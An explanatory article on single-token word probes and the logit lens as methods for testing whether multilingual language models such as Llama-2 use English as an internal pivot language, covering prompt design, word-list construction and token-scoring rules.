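# Single-token word probes for the language of a model's hidden states

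## Hidden states and early decoding before 2024

A single-token word probe measures which language a language model's hidden states favour at its intermediate layers. The researcher gives the model a prompt, in Chinese for example, that has exactly one correct next word, then converts the hidden state after an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next word and compares the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English translation. Repeating this for every layer shows whether the English word is more probable in earlier layers and, if so, where the Chinese word overtakes it. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, February 2024) introduced the method, using translation, repetition and fill-in-the-blank prompts.

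They wanted to know whether models trained mostly on English text use English as a pivot language, an intermediate step between input and output. If a model does, its answers in Estonian or Chinese could carry over English vocabulary, grammar and metaphors. If not, something else must explain its competence in languages that make up a tiny part of its training text.

The method depends on the internal layout of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and on a decoding technique from 2020.

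### Tokens and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each of which is an entry in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Llama-2, the 2023 model family from Meta on which Wendler and colleagues tried their probe, has 32,000.

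A vocabulary usually consists of the character sequences that occur most often in a large body of text. A frequent word therefore gets its own token, while a rare one is split into pieces. GPT-2, for example, splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive". When most of the text is English, words in other languages are split more often. Among the words that Wendler and colleagues used with Llama-2, 55% of the French words were single tokens, compared with 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

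The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table called the embedding matrix. In the smallest Llama-2 model this vector has 4,096 entries, in the largest 8,192. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest model, 80 in the largest), and each layer adds something to it:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

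Here *i* is the token's position in the text and *j* is the layer number. The function *f* stands for everything the layer computes. Its inputs are the vectors at position *i* and all earlier positions, which is how information from the start of a prompt reaches its end. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state, or a "latent" in some papers.

After the last layer the model has to turn a hidden state into a prediction. It rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product of the hidden state with a token's row is a single number, the token's logit. The more closely the hidden state points in the direction of a row, the higher the logit. A function called the softmax then converts the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

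$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Training adjusts all the layers so that the final hidden state at each position gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The state at the last position of a prompt therefore yields the first token of the answer, and word probes examine this state.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that many larger models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, use separate matrices. They also found that training shapes a shared matrix mainly for output. Early decoding needs only the unembedding matrix.

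### The logit lens

A hidden state has the same length after every layer, so the unembedding matrix can be applied after any of them. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied it to the intermediate layers of GPT-2 and found that the results often made sense. This method, called the logit lens, decodes an intermediate hidden state into tokens as though it were the final one, and it requires no further training.

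To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a toy model has eight layers, hidden states of two numbers, and a vocabulary of three tokens: "flower", "花" (Chinese for "flower") and "stone". The prompt is a request for the Chinese translation of the French word *fleur*. The hidden state at the last position is (2.8, 0.4) after layer 5 and (−0.8, 5.6) after layer 8, so layers 6 to 8 together add (−3.6, 5.2).

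Llama-2's normalisation, leaving out its learned rescaling, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. At layer 5 the vector is (2.8, 0.4) and its root mean square is 2, so the normalised state is (1.4, 0.2). The row for "flower" in the unembedding matrix is (2, 0), so its logit is 2 × 1.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 2.8. The same calculation gives 0.4 for "花" and −1.6 for "stone". The exponentials of the three logits are 16.44, 1.49 and 0.20, and dividing each by their sum, 18.14, gives the probabilities. After layer 8 the root mean square is 4 and the normalised state is (−0.2, 1.4).

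| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit after layer 5 | Probability after layer 5 | Logit after layer 8 | Probability after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (2, 0) | 2.8 | 0.91 | −0.4 | 0.04 |
| 花 | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| stone | (−1, −1) | −1.6 | 0.01 | −1.2 | 0.02 |

This calculation gives the model's ordinary output when applied at layer 8. Applying it at layer 5 instead is the logit lens, which yields the English word in this invented example. The softmax turns any vector into probabilities that add up to one, so the lens always returns a top token, even for a state that has nothing to do with the next word. Evidence that a decoded token means something has to come from the pattern across layers and prompts.

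nostalgebraist applied the lens to a 48-layer version of GPT-2, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the network the model's final prediction was usually among the top candidates. For example, after the fragment "aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" at later ones.

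Decoding a model's middle states with its unembedding matrix is not guaranteed to work. One could build a model that computes the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the unembedding matrix would turn its middle states into gibberish. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why real models do not behave this way. Each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same directions in use from layer to layer. The usual training penalty on large weights also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

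In the same post, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the logit lens ranked that word low until the last few layers. Since the model had to copy the word from earlier in the text, it must have carried the information all along, in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't convert into the token "plasma". The logit lens recovers only the hidden state's current guess at the next word, not the other information it holds for later computation.

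Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, the smallest OPT model and BLOOM, a large multilingual model. At more than half of the layers in BLOOM and the OPT model, the top token was often the input token. This would be a serious problem in a study of language, because a token repeated from a French prompt is French regardless of how the model is processing it.

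They also found that, averaged over many texts, the lens gave certain tokens more probability than the model's final output did. This bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of one GPT-Neo model. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. If the overweighted tokens were mostly English, a researcher would find English in the middle layers regardless of the prompt.

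Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It is a logit lens with a learned correction for each layer in front of it: the hidden state *h* at layer *j* becomes

$$A_j h + b_j$$

before normalisation and unembedding, and training sets the matrix *A* and the vector *b* so that the decoded probabilities come as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. The documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software gives the reason for the correction: the representations may rotate, shift or stretch from one layer to the next.

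Training the correction to match the model's final prediction makes it poorly suited to testing whether the model detours through English. The final prediction for a Chinese prompt is a Chinese word, so the correction learns to map even an English-like state onto Chinese. Wendler and colleagues therefore used the plain logit lens.

### Beliefs about English as a pivot

Before 2024, the closest evidence on the language of models' hidden states came from encoders, which turn a text into vectors rather than continuing it. The best studied was multilingual BERT, or mBERT, a 12-layer model from Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. After further training on a task in English alone, it could often do the same task in Russian or Arabic, which suggested that its hidden states represented something common to the languages.

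Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, looked for the layers responsible for transfer between languages. They replaced the learned weights of two layers at a time with random ones, trained the model on English sentence parsing, and tested it on other languages. Resetting the bottom two layers lowered accuracy by about 1 point in English but by almost 16 points on average in the other languages. Resetting the top two barely changed accuracy in either case. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages and that the upper ones are "language-agnostic". The similarity between hidden states for matching English and Russian sentences rose up to layer 5 and then fell. Muller and colleagues acknowledged that an earlier study, on a task closer to reasoning, had found no such alignment.

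The neutrality was only partial, since mBERT's hidden states held information about the language alongside a shared component. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020) averaged these states over a sentence and trained a simple classifier to identify the language. It was right 96% of the time across 73 languages, better than dedicated language-identification software. Much of the language signal seemed to be a constant offset, as *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) had already observed. When Libovický and colleagues subtracted each language's average state, accuracy fell to 85%, still far above chance. These results don't settle the pivot question, because a high similarity between English and Russian states doesn't show which of the two languages the shared component is closer to.

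For models that generate text, the evidence came from their behaviour. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of having a model solve school mathematics problems step by step, using 250 problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. Averaged over the ten languages and English, GPT-3 solved 26.4% when it reasoned in the language of the question, 31.6% when it reasoned in English, and 45.6% when Google Translate first put the question into English. PaLM, a much stronger Google model whose training text was 78% English, solved 48.1%, 51.3% and 55.0% under the same three conditions. One exception was Thai, where PaLM did best when it reasoned in Thai.

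Google Translate is a separate system with its own training data, so some of that gain could have come from the translator. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by having each model translate the input itself and then solve the task using its own translation. The average accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA across five tasks rose from 43.1% to 46.6%. Every model in their main comparison improved on average, though the smallest gained 0.3 points and did worse on three of the five tasks.

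These results suggested that models work best in English. They are weaker evidence about whether models use English internally, and arguably they suggest that models don't, because a model that already translated everything into English internally, and did it well, should gain little from translating explicitly. The gain is consistent with a model that has no internal pivot language or one whose internal translation is poor.

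Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English*, describe the alternatives more precisely. A model might keep one store of knowledge that all its languages share, keep a separate store for each language, or translate into a dominant language. They tried to distinguish these possibilities by the model's performance on prompts translated back and forth. They found that GPT models answered fairly consistently when the right answer did not depend on the language of the question, but were unreliable when it did. But this was also a test of outputs, and different internal arrangements can produce the same output.

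Public discussion was less careful. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 article from the Estonian broadcaster ERR that said the machine "thinks in English" and translates "at the last moment into Estonian". They knew of no earlier study that had checked such a claim against a model's hidden states.

The logit lens decodes a model's middle layers into a probability for each token, but these probabilities don't directly show which language the model is using, because many tokens are shared between languages. "An" is an article in English, a preposition in German and the word for "year" in French. Many short fragments could begin words in several languages, and numerals and punctuation marks belong to no language. If "an" comes out of a middle layer while Llama-2 is processing a French prompt, the model may have switched to English, or it may be about to produce the French word for "year".

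## The three prompt tasks of 2024 and their word lists

To avoid the ambiguity of tokens like "an", Wendler and colleagues wrote prompts for which the next token had to be obvious and belong to only one language.

The first criterion makes the measurement much simpler. Most texts can continue in many ways, and a token decoded from a middle layer could be the start of any of them. After a prompt whose only sensible answer is 花 ("flower"), the researcher needs only the probabilities of the Chinese word and the English one. Knowing the answer also helps to rule out false results from a possible general bias in the logit lens toward English tokens. Such a bias would spread extra probability over thousands of English words and wouldn't single out "flower" whenever the answer is 花.

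### The prompts

Wendler and colleagues designed three text-completion tasks: translation, repetition and cloze (filling in a blank). A translation prompt gives four words in one language with their translations into another, then a fifth word without its translation. In shortened form, a prompt from French to Chinese looks like this:

```
Français: "vertu" - 中文: "德"
Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪"
[two more pairs]
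Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

The label 中文 means "Chinese", and the French words mean "virtue", "snow" and "flower". A repetition prompt has the same layout, with Chinese on both sides:

```
中文: "德" - 中文: "德"
中文: "雪" - 中文: "雪"
[two more pairs]
中文: "花" - 中文: "
```

A cloze prompt consists of two descriptions with their answers and a third description without one. Wendler and colleagues give an example in English, as it stood before translation into the other languages. Shortened and slightly reworded, it looks like this:

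```
A "___" is needed for sports such as soccer. Answer: "ball".
[a second description, with the answer "rock"]
A "___" is a common gift and grows in gardens. Answer: "
```

The gap comes at the start of the sentence, where a model that processes text from left to right has no information about the missing word. Asking for the answer at the end solves this problem because the model has already processed the whole description.

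Wendler and colleagues made one prompt for each target word and drew the worked examples at random from the rest of the word list. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reused the three tasks in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* to study models trained on Japanese. They preferred worked examples to an instruction such as "Translate this word into Chinese" because an instruction has to be in some language, and an English one might bring English into the hidden states. The French-to-Chinese prompt above contains no English, so if "flower" comes out of a middle layer, the model can't have copied it from the prompt.

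### The opening quotation mark

All three prompts end just after an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to start the answer. If they ended at the colon, the correct next token would be the quotation mark, which belongs to no language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) reused the translation template and judged success by the answer's first token. When the answer is *nuage*, French for "cloud", the model should continue with "nu".

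Wendler and colleagues apply the logit lens after every layer at the last position in the prompt, the quotation mark after which the model predicts the Chinese word. Earlier positions wouldn't work because the model predicts other tokens there. At *fleur*, for example, it predicts the closing quotation mark. At the last position, the model has to combine the meaning of *fleur* with the choice of Chinese, both of which come from earlier in the prompt.

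Ending the prompts with a quotation mark also keeps a known logit lens error from counting toward either language. Belrose and colleagues had found that in some models the lens often returns the input token, which here would be the quotation mark.

### What each task requires

To complete the translation prompt, a model needs the meaning of *fleur* and the language of the answer. The repetition prompt already contains the answer, so the model can copy it without using its meaning. The cloze prompt contains neither the answer nor a translation of it, so the model has to find the word from a description and produce it in the language of the sentence. Wendler and colleagues describe translation and cloze as semantic tasks and repetition as a purely syntactic one.

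Comparing the tasks can narrow down why English appears in the middle layers, if it does. During translation from French to Chinese, English might appear because the model learned to connect the two languages through it. Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, so it probably contained far more French–English and Chinese–English translation pairs than French–Chinese ones. A Chinese cloze prompt doesn't require translation, so English in the middle layers would need another explanation, such as a tendency to retrieve word meanings in a form close to English. If English were just as strong during repetition, that explanation would become doubtful too, since copying a word doesn't require its meaning.

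Repetition is an imperfect control, however. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need some semantic understanding to recognise the task as copying, in which case even a repetition prompt would pass through the layers that handle meaning.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) remade all three for Llama-2 and for Aya-23 and Apertus, two models that perform better across languages. Copying gave the highest and sharpest late-layer probabilities for the prompt's language. In the cloze task, the peaks were lower and probability was spread across more languages, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23. They attribute the difference to the fact that a model can copy the answer from the prompt in the copying task. A low probability for the Chinese word in a cloze prompt may therefore reflect only the model's uncertainty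 about the answer, rather than its use of another language.

A full repetition prompt also contains more Chinese than a French-to-Chinese translation prompt: nine words instead of four, not counting the labels. The extra Chinese alone could raise the probability of a Chinese answer. Both prompts end with the label 中文, a colon and a quotation mark, so the ending can't explain a difference between them. Cloze is harder to compare with either, because it has two worked examples instead of four and its text is much longer.

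The worked examples and labels can affect the result within a single task as well. Before the model reaches *fleur*, it processes four Chinese answers and several labels marking the language as Chinese. These should favour Chinese, so they are unlikely to cause the English in the middle layers. But they could make the Chinese word appear at an earlier layer than it would in ordinary text, where no label marks the language of the next word. The prompts also don't separate the effect of the label from that of the examples. Keeping the four pairs and replacing 中文 with an arbitrary symbol could separate them.

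There is some evidence that the early layers respond mainly to the prompt's layout. Dumas and colleagues copied hidden states between prompts in the smallest Llama-2 model, varying the examples and the template. They concluded that before layer 11 the last token's state carried information about the template but none specific to the translation task. If so, the absence of both "花" and "flower" from those layers is not evidence about language, because the relevant information has not yet reached that position.

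### When the answer is not obvious

A model may not produce an answer that a person would find obvious. Wendler and colleagues also tried the three tasks in Estonian, which is rare in Llama-2's training text, using the smallest model. On the cloze task, its probability of success after the last layer was 0%. They suggested that accepting synonyms, or having people instead of GPT-4 write the examples, might improve this. The first criterion depends on the model's own output, so if the final layer doesn't produce the Estonian word, there is no switch from English to Estonian to locate.

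Some of the descriptions have more than one good answer, even in English. "Stone" fits the description of a rock about as well as "rock" does, and "rose" fits the description of something people give as a gift and grow in gardens. A model that prefers "stone" gets no credit for English, even though "stone" is a sensible English answer.

Synonyms cause the same problem in translation, so Dumas and colleagues replaced the single accepted translation with all the expressions listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and encyclopedia. For the concept of a shop, they accept *commerce*, *magasin* and *boutique* in French. The original design, with one accepted word per language, could underestimate either language. The risk is probably greater for French, German and Russian, because Wendler and colleagues translated those words from English. The description was written for the English word,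 whose translation may be only one of several options.

### Building the word list

Wendler and colleagues started with Chinese, which has many single-token words and no spaces between words. They scanned Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words with a single-token English translation. GPT-4 wrote a sentence beginning with each English word, and masking the word turned the sentence into a cloze description.

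Wendler and colleagues used the machine translation service DeepL to translate the words and cloze sentences into German, French and Russian. They submitted each word with its cloze sentence so that DeepL could translate ambiguous words correctly. They then dropped a word if its translation began with the same token as the English word, since that token would not reveal the language, or if its translation differed from the word in the translated sentence.

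| Language | Target words | Single-token words | Share | Prompts translating into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% | – |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% | 118 |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% | 120 |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% | 115 |

The target words in the table come from the repetition and cloze tasks. Only the Chinese–English pairs have a single token for each word, so researchers can read both probabilities directly from the logit lens output. In the other languages, many answers span several tokens, so the probe has to rely on their beginnings.

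The French list is short mainly because of the filter for shared beginnings. As the last column shows, 118 French words could serve as questions in French-to-Chinese prompts, but only 56 remained as answers in French. French and English have many words of common origin, which often start with the same token. Wendler and colleagues give the example of "photograph", which DeepL translated as *photographier*; both start with "photo". Russian uses a different alphabet and lost hardly any words, with 115 usable as questions and 115 as answers. The French results therefore describe words that look unlike their English translations, and may not hold for the many that look alike.

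For the main translation experiment, Wendler and colleagues combined 353 prompts for translating German, French and Russian words into Chinese. The Chinese list has only 139 entries, so most of its words must appear two or three times, once for each source language. The confidence intervals use the prompt as the unit of observation, so they probably understate how much the results would change with different words.

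Single-character words make Chinese convenient, but they can be ambiguous. Zhong and colleagues avoided them in Chinese and Japanese for this reason and used two-character words instead. The character 德 in the example prompt can mean "virtue", but it is also short for Germany. A common modern word for a virtue is 美德, which begins with a different character, so a model that gave this correct answer would receive no credit. The worked examples reduce the problem, since their four answers each have one character, which suggests that the fifth should too.

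Zhong and colleagues built their own list of 166 items from a database that compares Japanese and Chinese vocabulary. They chose word pairs with the same meaning but different characters, had GPT-4 translate them into English and French, and checked the translations. The list includes abstract words such as "principle".

### How the selection may favour English

The scan for the 2024 target words kept only words with a one-token English form, which excluded words that are a single token in Chinese or German but several in English. Because single-token words are mostly frequent ones, this rule selects common English words.

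The rule could produce an English reading even from a hidden state that favours no language. Suppose the state represents the idea of a cloud. The unembedding matrix has a row for "cloud", and training can align this row with the idea. If the tokenizer splits *nuage*, no row represents the whole French word, and the row for "nu" is also used for other words, such as *nuance*. The logit lens could then give "cloud" a high probability simply because English has a suitable token and French doesn't. This concern is strongest for Russian, where 87% of the target words consist of several tokens.

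The Chinese–English pairs remove this difference in length, which makes them the best evidence in the study. But English text was almost 700 times as common as Chinese in Llama-2's training, so the model had many more chances to connect an English token with its meaning. Adding words that are a single token in Chinese and several in English would test how much the selection matters. If their English forms still appeared first, the one-token rule could not be the cause.

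The cloze sentences give English another advantage. GPT-4 wrote them in English and DeepL translated them, so a Chinese prompt may keep some of the English original's word order and choice of details. These features could cause some of the English in the middle layers. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4 write a description of each word separately in each language.

### What the list leaves out

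Wendler and colleagues note that most of the selected words are nouns. Nouns suit the method because they usually have a dictionary form that can serve as the answer to a prompt. French verbs have many forms where English verbs have few, and prepositions and articles have no meaning that a description could identify. The results therefore cover only a small part of what a model does when it writes a sentence, leaving out grammar, inflection and word order.

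Nouns may not be typical. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-70B, a later Meta model, as it continued a French sentence about a boat. The nouns *eau* (water), *lac* (lake) and *soleil* (sun) appeared in English in the intermediate layers, but the other parts of speech did not. If the pattern holds beyond this one sentence, a list made up mostly of nouns exaggerates how much English the logit lens would find in ordinary French text.

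The list also lacks rare words, because a rare word seldom has its own token in either language. Later lists have not fully corrected this. Dumas and colleagues used 200 words for picturable things, taken from a Basic English list, for a further task in which the model writes definitions. They acknowledge that they studied only very simple concepts and that more complex ones might behave differently.

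The 2024 list also doesn't test words that are tied to one culture. Dumas and colleagues mention the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods. The Chinese 孝, roughly the duty to respect and care for one's parents, is similar, since English needs a phrase such as "filial piety" to express it. Neither word could be on a list that requires a one-token English translation. If a model does pass through English on its way to such a word, it has to use a phrase or an approximation, and a probe for one known English token would miss it.

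## Assigning a token to one language

A word list gives the correct answer in each language studied, but the logit lens returns probabilities for tokens, so a researcher comparing languages needs a rule for which tokens count toward which answer. The second criterion of Wendler and colleagues is that each candidate language (a language whose answer the researcher scores) has its own set of tokens, and no token may appear in two sets.

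The rule is easy to apply when both answers are single tokens. It is harder to apply when a word has several possible beginnings, and researchers revised the rule repeatedly between 2024 and 2026.

### Starting tokens and the language score

A tokenizer normally splits a word in one fixed way, but a model can write the same word with other token sequences. For example, Llama-2 can produce "flower" as a single token or as "flow" followed by "er". A high probability for "flow" may therefore mean that the model is about to write "flower", but a score based only on the whole-word token would not count that probability.

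Wendler and colleagues search Llama-2's vocabulary for every token that can begin the target word *w*, a set they call Start(*w*). The language score is the total lens probability of these tokens:

$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \in \mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)} P\left(x_{n+1} = t \mid h_n^{(j)}\right)$$

Here *w* with the subscript ℓ is the target word in language ℓ, *h* is the hidden state after layer *j* at the last position *n* of the prompt, and *x* is the next token.

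The search covers each word with and without a leading space, because Llama-2's vocabulary stores a space as part of the token that follows it. For "flower" it finds eight tokens:

| Form | Starting tokens of "flower" |
|---|---|
| Without a leading space | f, fl, flow |
| With a leading space | f, fl, flo, flow, flower |

The vocabulary contains the whole English word only as a token with a leading space. In the prompts, the answer comes directly after a quotation mark, so a correctly formatted English answer would have to start with "flow", "fl" or "f". If the search left out tokens with a leading space, the score would miss the only token that contains the whole word.

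The set for 花 contains the character itself and the first of the three bytes that encode it. Suppose the lens assigns a probability of 0.40 to "flower" with a leading space, 0.05 to "flow" with a leading space, 0.03 to "fl" and 0.02 to "f". It also assigns 0.04 to 花, 0.01 to the byte, and nothing to the other starting tokens. The English score is then 0.50 and the Chinese score is 0.05. The remaining 0.45 is on tokens that begin neither answer.

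The score includes some probability that belongs to other words. "Flow" is itself a word, "fl" also begins "flag", and "f" begins words in dozens of languages. Every way of writing "flower" starts with one of the eight tokens, so at the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own output, the score is an upper bound on the probability that the model writes the target word.

The score can also miss a sensible answer. All eight tokens are lower-case, so "Flower" with a capital letter earns English no credit.

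### Words with the same beginning

The language is ambiguous again when two answers share a starting token. If the lens assigns a probability of 0.9 to "photo", then "photograph" and *photographier* both score at least 0.9. The 2024 filter removed such pairs for this reason.

Wendler and colleagues do not say whether a single shared letter was enough to exclude a word. The tokens "f" and "fl" can begin both "flower" and *fleur*. If the filter allowed such short overlaps, a hidden state that favours *fleur* would also raise the English score, and some of the English measured in the middle layers would be due to shared spelling.

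About half of the French words dropped out, which suggests a strict filter. Four of the five French words in the sample prompt (*vertu*, *siège*, *montagne* and *fleur*) begin with the same letter as their English translations, so a rule based on the first letter alone could plausibly have this effect. German also shares many everyday nouns with English, yet only 16 of 120 German words dropped out. This may be because German nouns are capitalized, so *Hand* begins with a different token from "hand".

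Even a strict filter compares a French answer only with the English word for the same thing. *Pain*, the French word for bread, would pass because it and "bread" start differently, although "pain" is also an English word. If the lens gave "pain" at a middle layer, the probe would count it as French. This is reasonable because the prompt is about bread, and the English word for suffering would not fit. Assigning the token to French therefore depends on the known meaning of the answer as well as on the token.

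### Bytes

Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255 usually written as two hexadecimal digits. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for most Chinese characters. Llama-2's vocabulary has a token for each possible byte, so the model can spell out a character that has no token of its own. The bytes of 花 are E8, 8A and B1, and the probability of the first byte, E8, counts toward the Chinese score.

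The byte E8 is a weak clue to the word 花. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, gives 花 the code point 82B1 in hexadecimal. For a three-byte character, UTF-8 puts the first of these four digits into the first byte, here the 8 in E8. The other three digits can each take 16 values, so E8 begins the encodings of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 code points. Besides 花, these include 茶 ("tea"), 草 ("grass") and 虎 ("tiger").

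All 4,096 are Chinese characters, so E8 still distinguishes Chinese from English. However, a hidden state that favours Chinese characters in general, without representing the concept of a flower, would raise the score for the correct Chinese answer. This error can only raise the Chinese score, so it makes an experiment less likely to find English in the middle layers.

The problem is worse for Russian. Every letter of the Russian alphabet begins with one of two bytes, D0 or D1, so all 115 Russian target words do too. Bulgarian letters begin with the same two bytes. Either byte can therefore show that the lens favours the Cyrillic script, but it can't distinguish Russian from Bulgarian or one Russian word from another.

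How much this matters depends on the tokenizer. Llama-2 has a token for 花, so the model may seldom use the byte to start that character. If a character has no token of its own, the model has to start with the byte. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, show the lens output for a prompt that translates the French *préparation* into Chinese. The expected answer is 准备, and the first byte of 准, E5, appears among the top tokens. Someone who searched the output only for readable characters would miss the Chinese answer.

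### Candidate languages

花 ("flower") and 山 ("mountain") are also ordinary Japanese words, with the same meanings as in Chinese. Wendler and colleagues compared Chinese with English and did not score Japanese separately, so their probe counts these tokens as Chinese even if the hidden state favours Japanese. Llama-2's training text gives no strong reason to rule Japanese out, since it was 0.10% Japanese and 0.13% Chinese, according to Zhong and colleagues.

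The same applies to tokens that look English. For the *préparation* prompt, the lens returns a token consisting of a space and "prepar", which Zhong and colleagues describe as English. The token can't begin the French word, which has an accent on the first *e*, but it can begin the Spanish *preparación* and the Italian *preparazione*. It counts as English only because neither Spanish nor Italian was a candidate.

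A word is therefore unambiguous only relative to a list of candidate languages, and a longer list makes the criterion harder to meet, because no two languages' words for the concept may share starting tokens. Two languages form one pair. The four languages in the dataset of Zhong and colleagues (English, French, Japanese and Chinese) form six, and the study by Bayazit and colleagues covers up to 27 languages, which would form 351. Few concepts are likely to have names that share no starting tokens across 27 languages.

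A short list may be enough to support a claim that a model favours English over Chinese, because confusing Chinese with Japanese doesn't affect the English score. Claims about a model trained mainly on Japanese require a way to tell Japanese tokens from Chinese ones.

### Scoring the whole word

Zhong and colleagues needed that separation when they studied such models in 2024. One of their word pairs is 原則 and 原则, the Japanese and simplified Chinese words for "principle".

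The first character is the same in both words, so Start(*w*) cannot tell them apart. Byte tokens don't help either, even for the characters that differ: 則 and 则 both begin with E5. Zhong and colleagues therefore score the whole word. Their procedure takes the lens probability of the first token at a given layer, adds that token to the prompt, runs the model again and takes the lens probability of the second token at the same layer. It continues to the end of the word and multiplies the results:

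$$P(w) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Suppose each character is one token, and the lens assigns probability 0.6 to 原 at some layer. With 原 added to the prompt, it assigns 0.7 to 則 and 0.2 to 则. The Japanese score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the Chinese score is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A score based on the first token alone would be 0.6 for both languages.

The method separates Japanese from simplified Chinese, but 原則 is also the word's form in traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. If a model answers a Chinese prompt with 原則, the probe counts the answer as Japanese. The pair for "preparation", Japanese 準備 and simplified 准备, has the same weakness. The pair for "music" works better because the word is 音楽 in Japanese, 音乐 in simplified Chinese and 音樂 in traditional Chinese. A list restricted to words that differ across all three would avoid the confusion but would be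 shorter.

Multiplying probabilities also lowers the score of words with more tokens. If the lens gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, a one-token word scores 0.80, a two-token word 0.64 and a four-token word 0.41. English words tend to have fewer tokens in a vocabulary built mostly from English text, so English can score higher even when the lens gives each correct token the same probability in both languages.

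Comparisons between models have the same problem, because their vocabularies differ. The three models that Zhong and colleagues tested in 2024 have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens (Llama-2), 43,176 (Swallow) and 96,867 (LLM-jp). If two tokenizers both have a token for 原, but only the first has one for 則 and the second needs three byte tokens for it, the word 原則 takes two tokens in the first model and four in the second. The second model could then have a lower Japanese score even if it favours Japanese just as strongly. Taking the *n*th root of the product corrects for length, and in the example with 0.8 for each token it gives 0.8 for every word, but the result is no longer the probability of a word.

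Adding the first token to the prompt also changes what the probe measures. The second probability comes from a hidden state one position later, after the model has processed 原. That character makes an English continuation unlikely and leaves mainly Chinese and Japanese ones. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore combines the state of interest, at the quotation mark, with a state that exists only because the researcher supplied part of the answer. For 原則 and 原则, the whole difference between the two scores comes from this later state.

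At the last layer, the product is a lower bound on the probability that the model writes the word, because it counts only one way of splitting the word into tokens. The sum over Start(*w*) is an upper bound. Reporting both would show how much the choice of score matters. If English leads by both measures at a given layer, neither word length nor stray probability on short tokens alone explains its lead.

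Whole-word scoring can't distinguish two languages when they spell a word identically, because the products are then equal too. Zhong and colleagues chose their word pairs to separate Japanese from Chinese and did not describe a similar check for English and French. In their 2025 study, one French-English model sometimes gave English answers a higher probability than expected. They attributed this to English words in the list that also exist in French.

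### Synonyms and forbidden overlaps

Dumas and colleagues use synonyms from BabelNet to expand each answer into a set of words. The German set for "cat", for example, contains both *Katze* and *Kater* (a male cat). The score is the total probability of all tokens that can begin any of these words. *Katze* and *Kater* both start with "Kat", which the sum should count only once.

Accepting synonyms can change which language has the higher probability. Suppose a hidden state represents a shop, and the lens assigns probabilities of 0.25 to the beginning of *magasin*, 0.20 to *boutique*, 0.05 to *commerce* and 0.35 to "shop". English leads by 0.35 to 0.25 if *magasin* is the only accepted French word, but French leads by 0.50 to 0.35 if all three are accepted. Each language needs an equally complete list, so the comparison would be unfair if BabelNet's English entry also contained "store" and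 the researcher left it out.

More synonyms also mean more starting tokens, so two languages are more likely to share one. Dumas and colleagues forbid such overlap. In one experiment, they followed two concepts at once in Italian, Chinese and English, which gave six sets of tokens, and no two sets could share a token. The rule applies across concepts as well as languages, so a rise in the score for one concept can't come from the other.

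This is a cleaner criterion than the 2024 filter, but it probably reduces the variety of the words. Dumas and colleagues drew the concepts in that experiment from a list of 200 words, yet the 200 prompt pairs contained only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. The ban on shared tokens may partly explain this.

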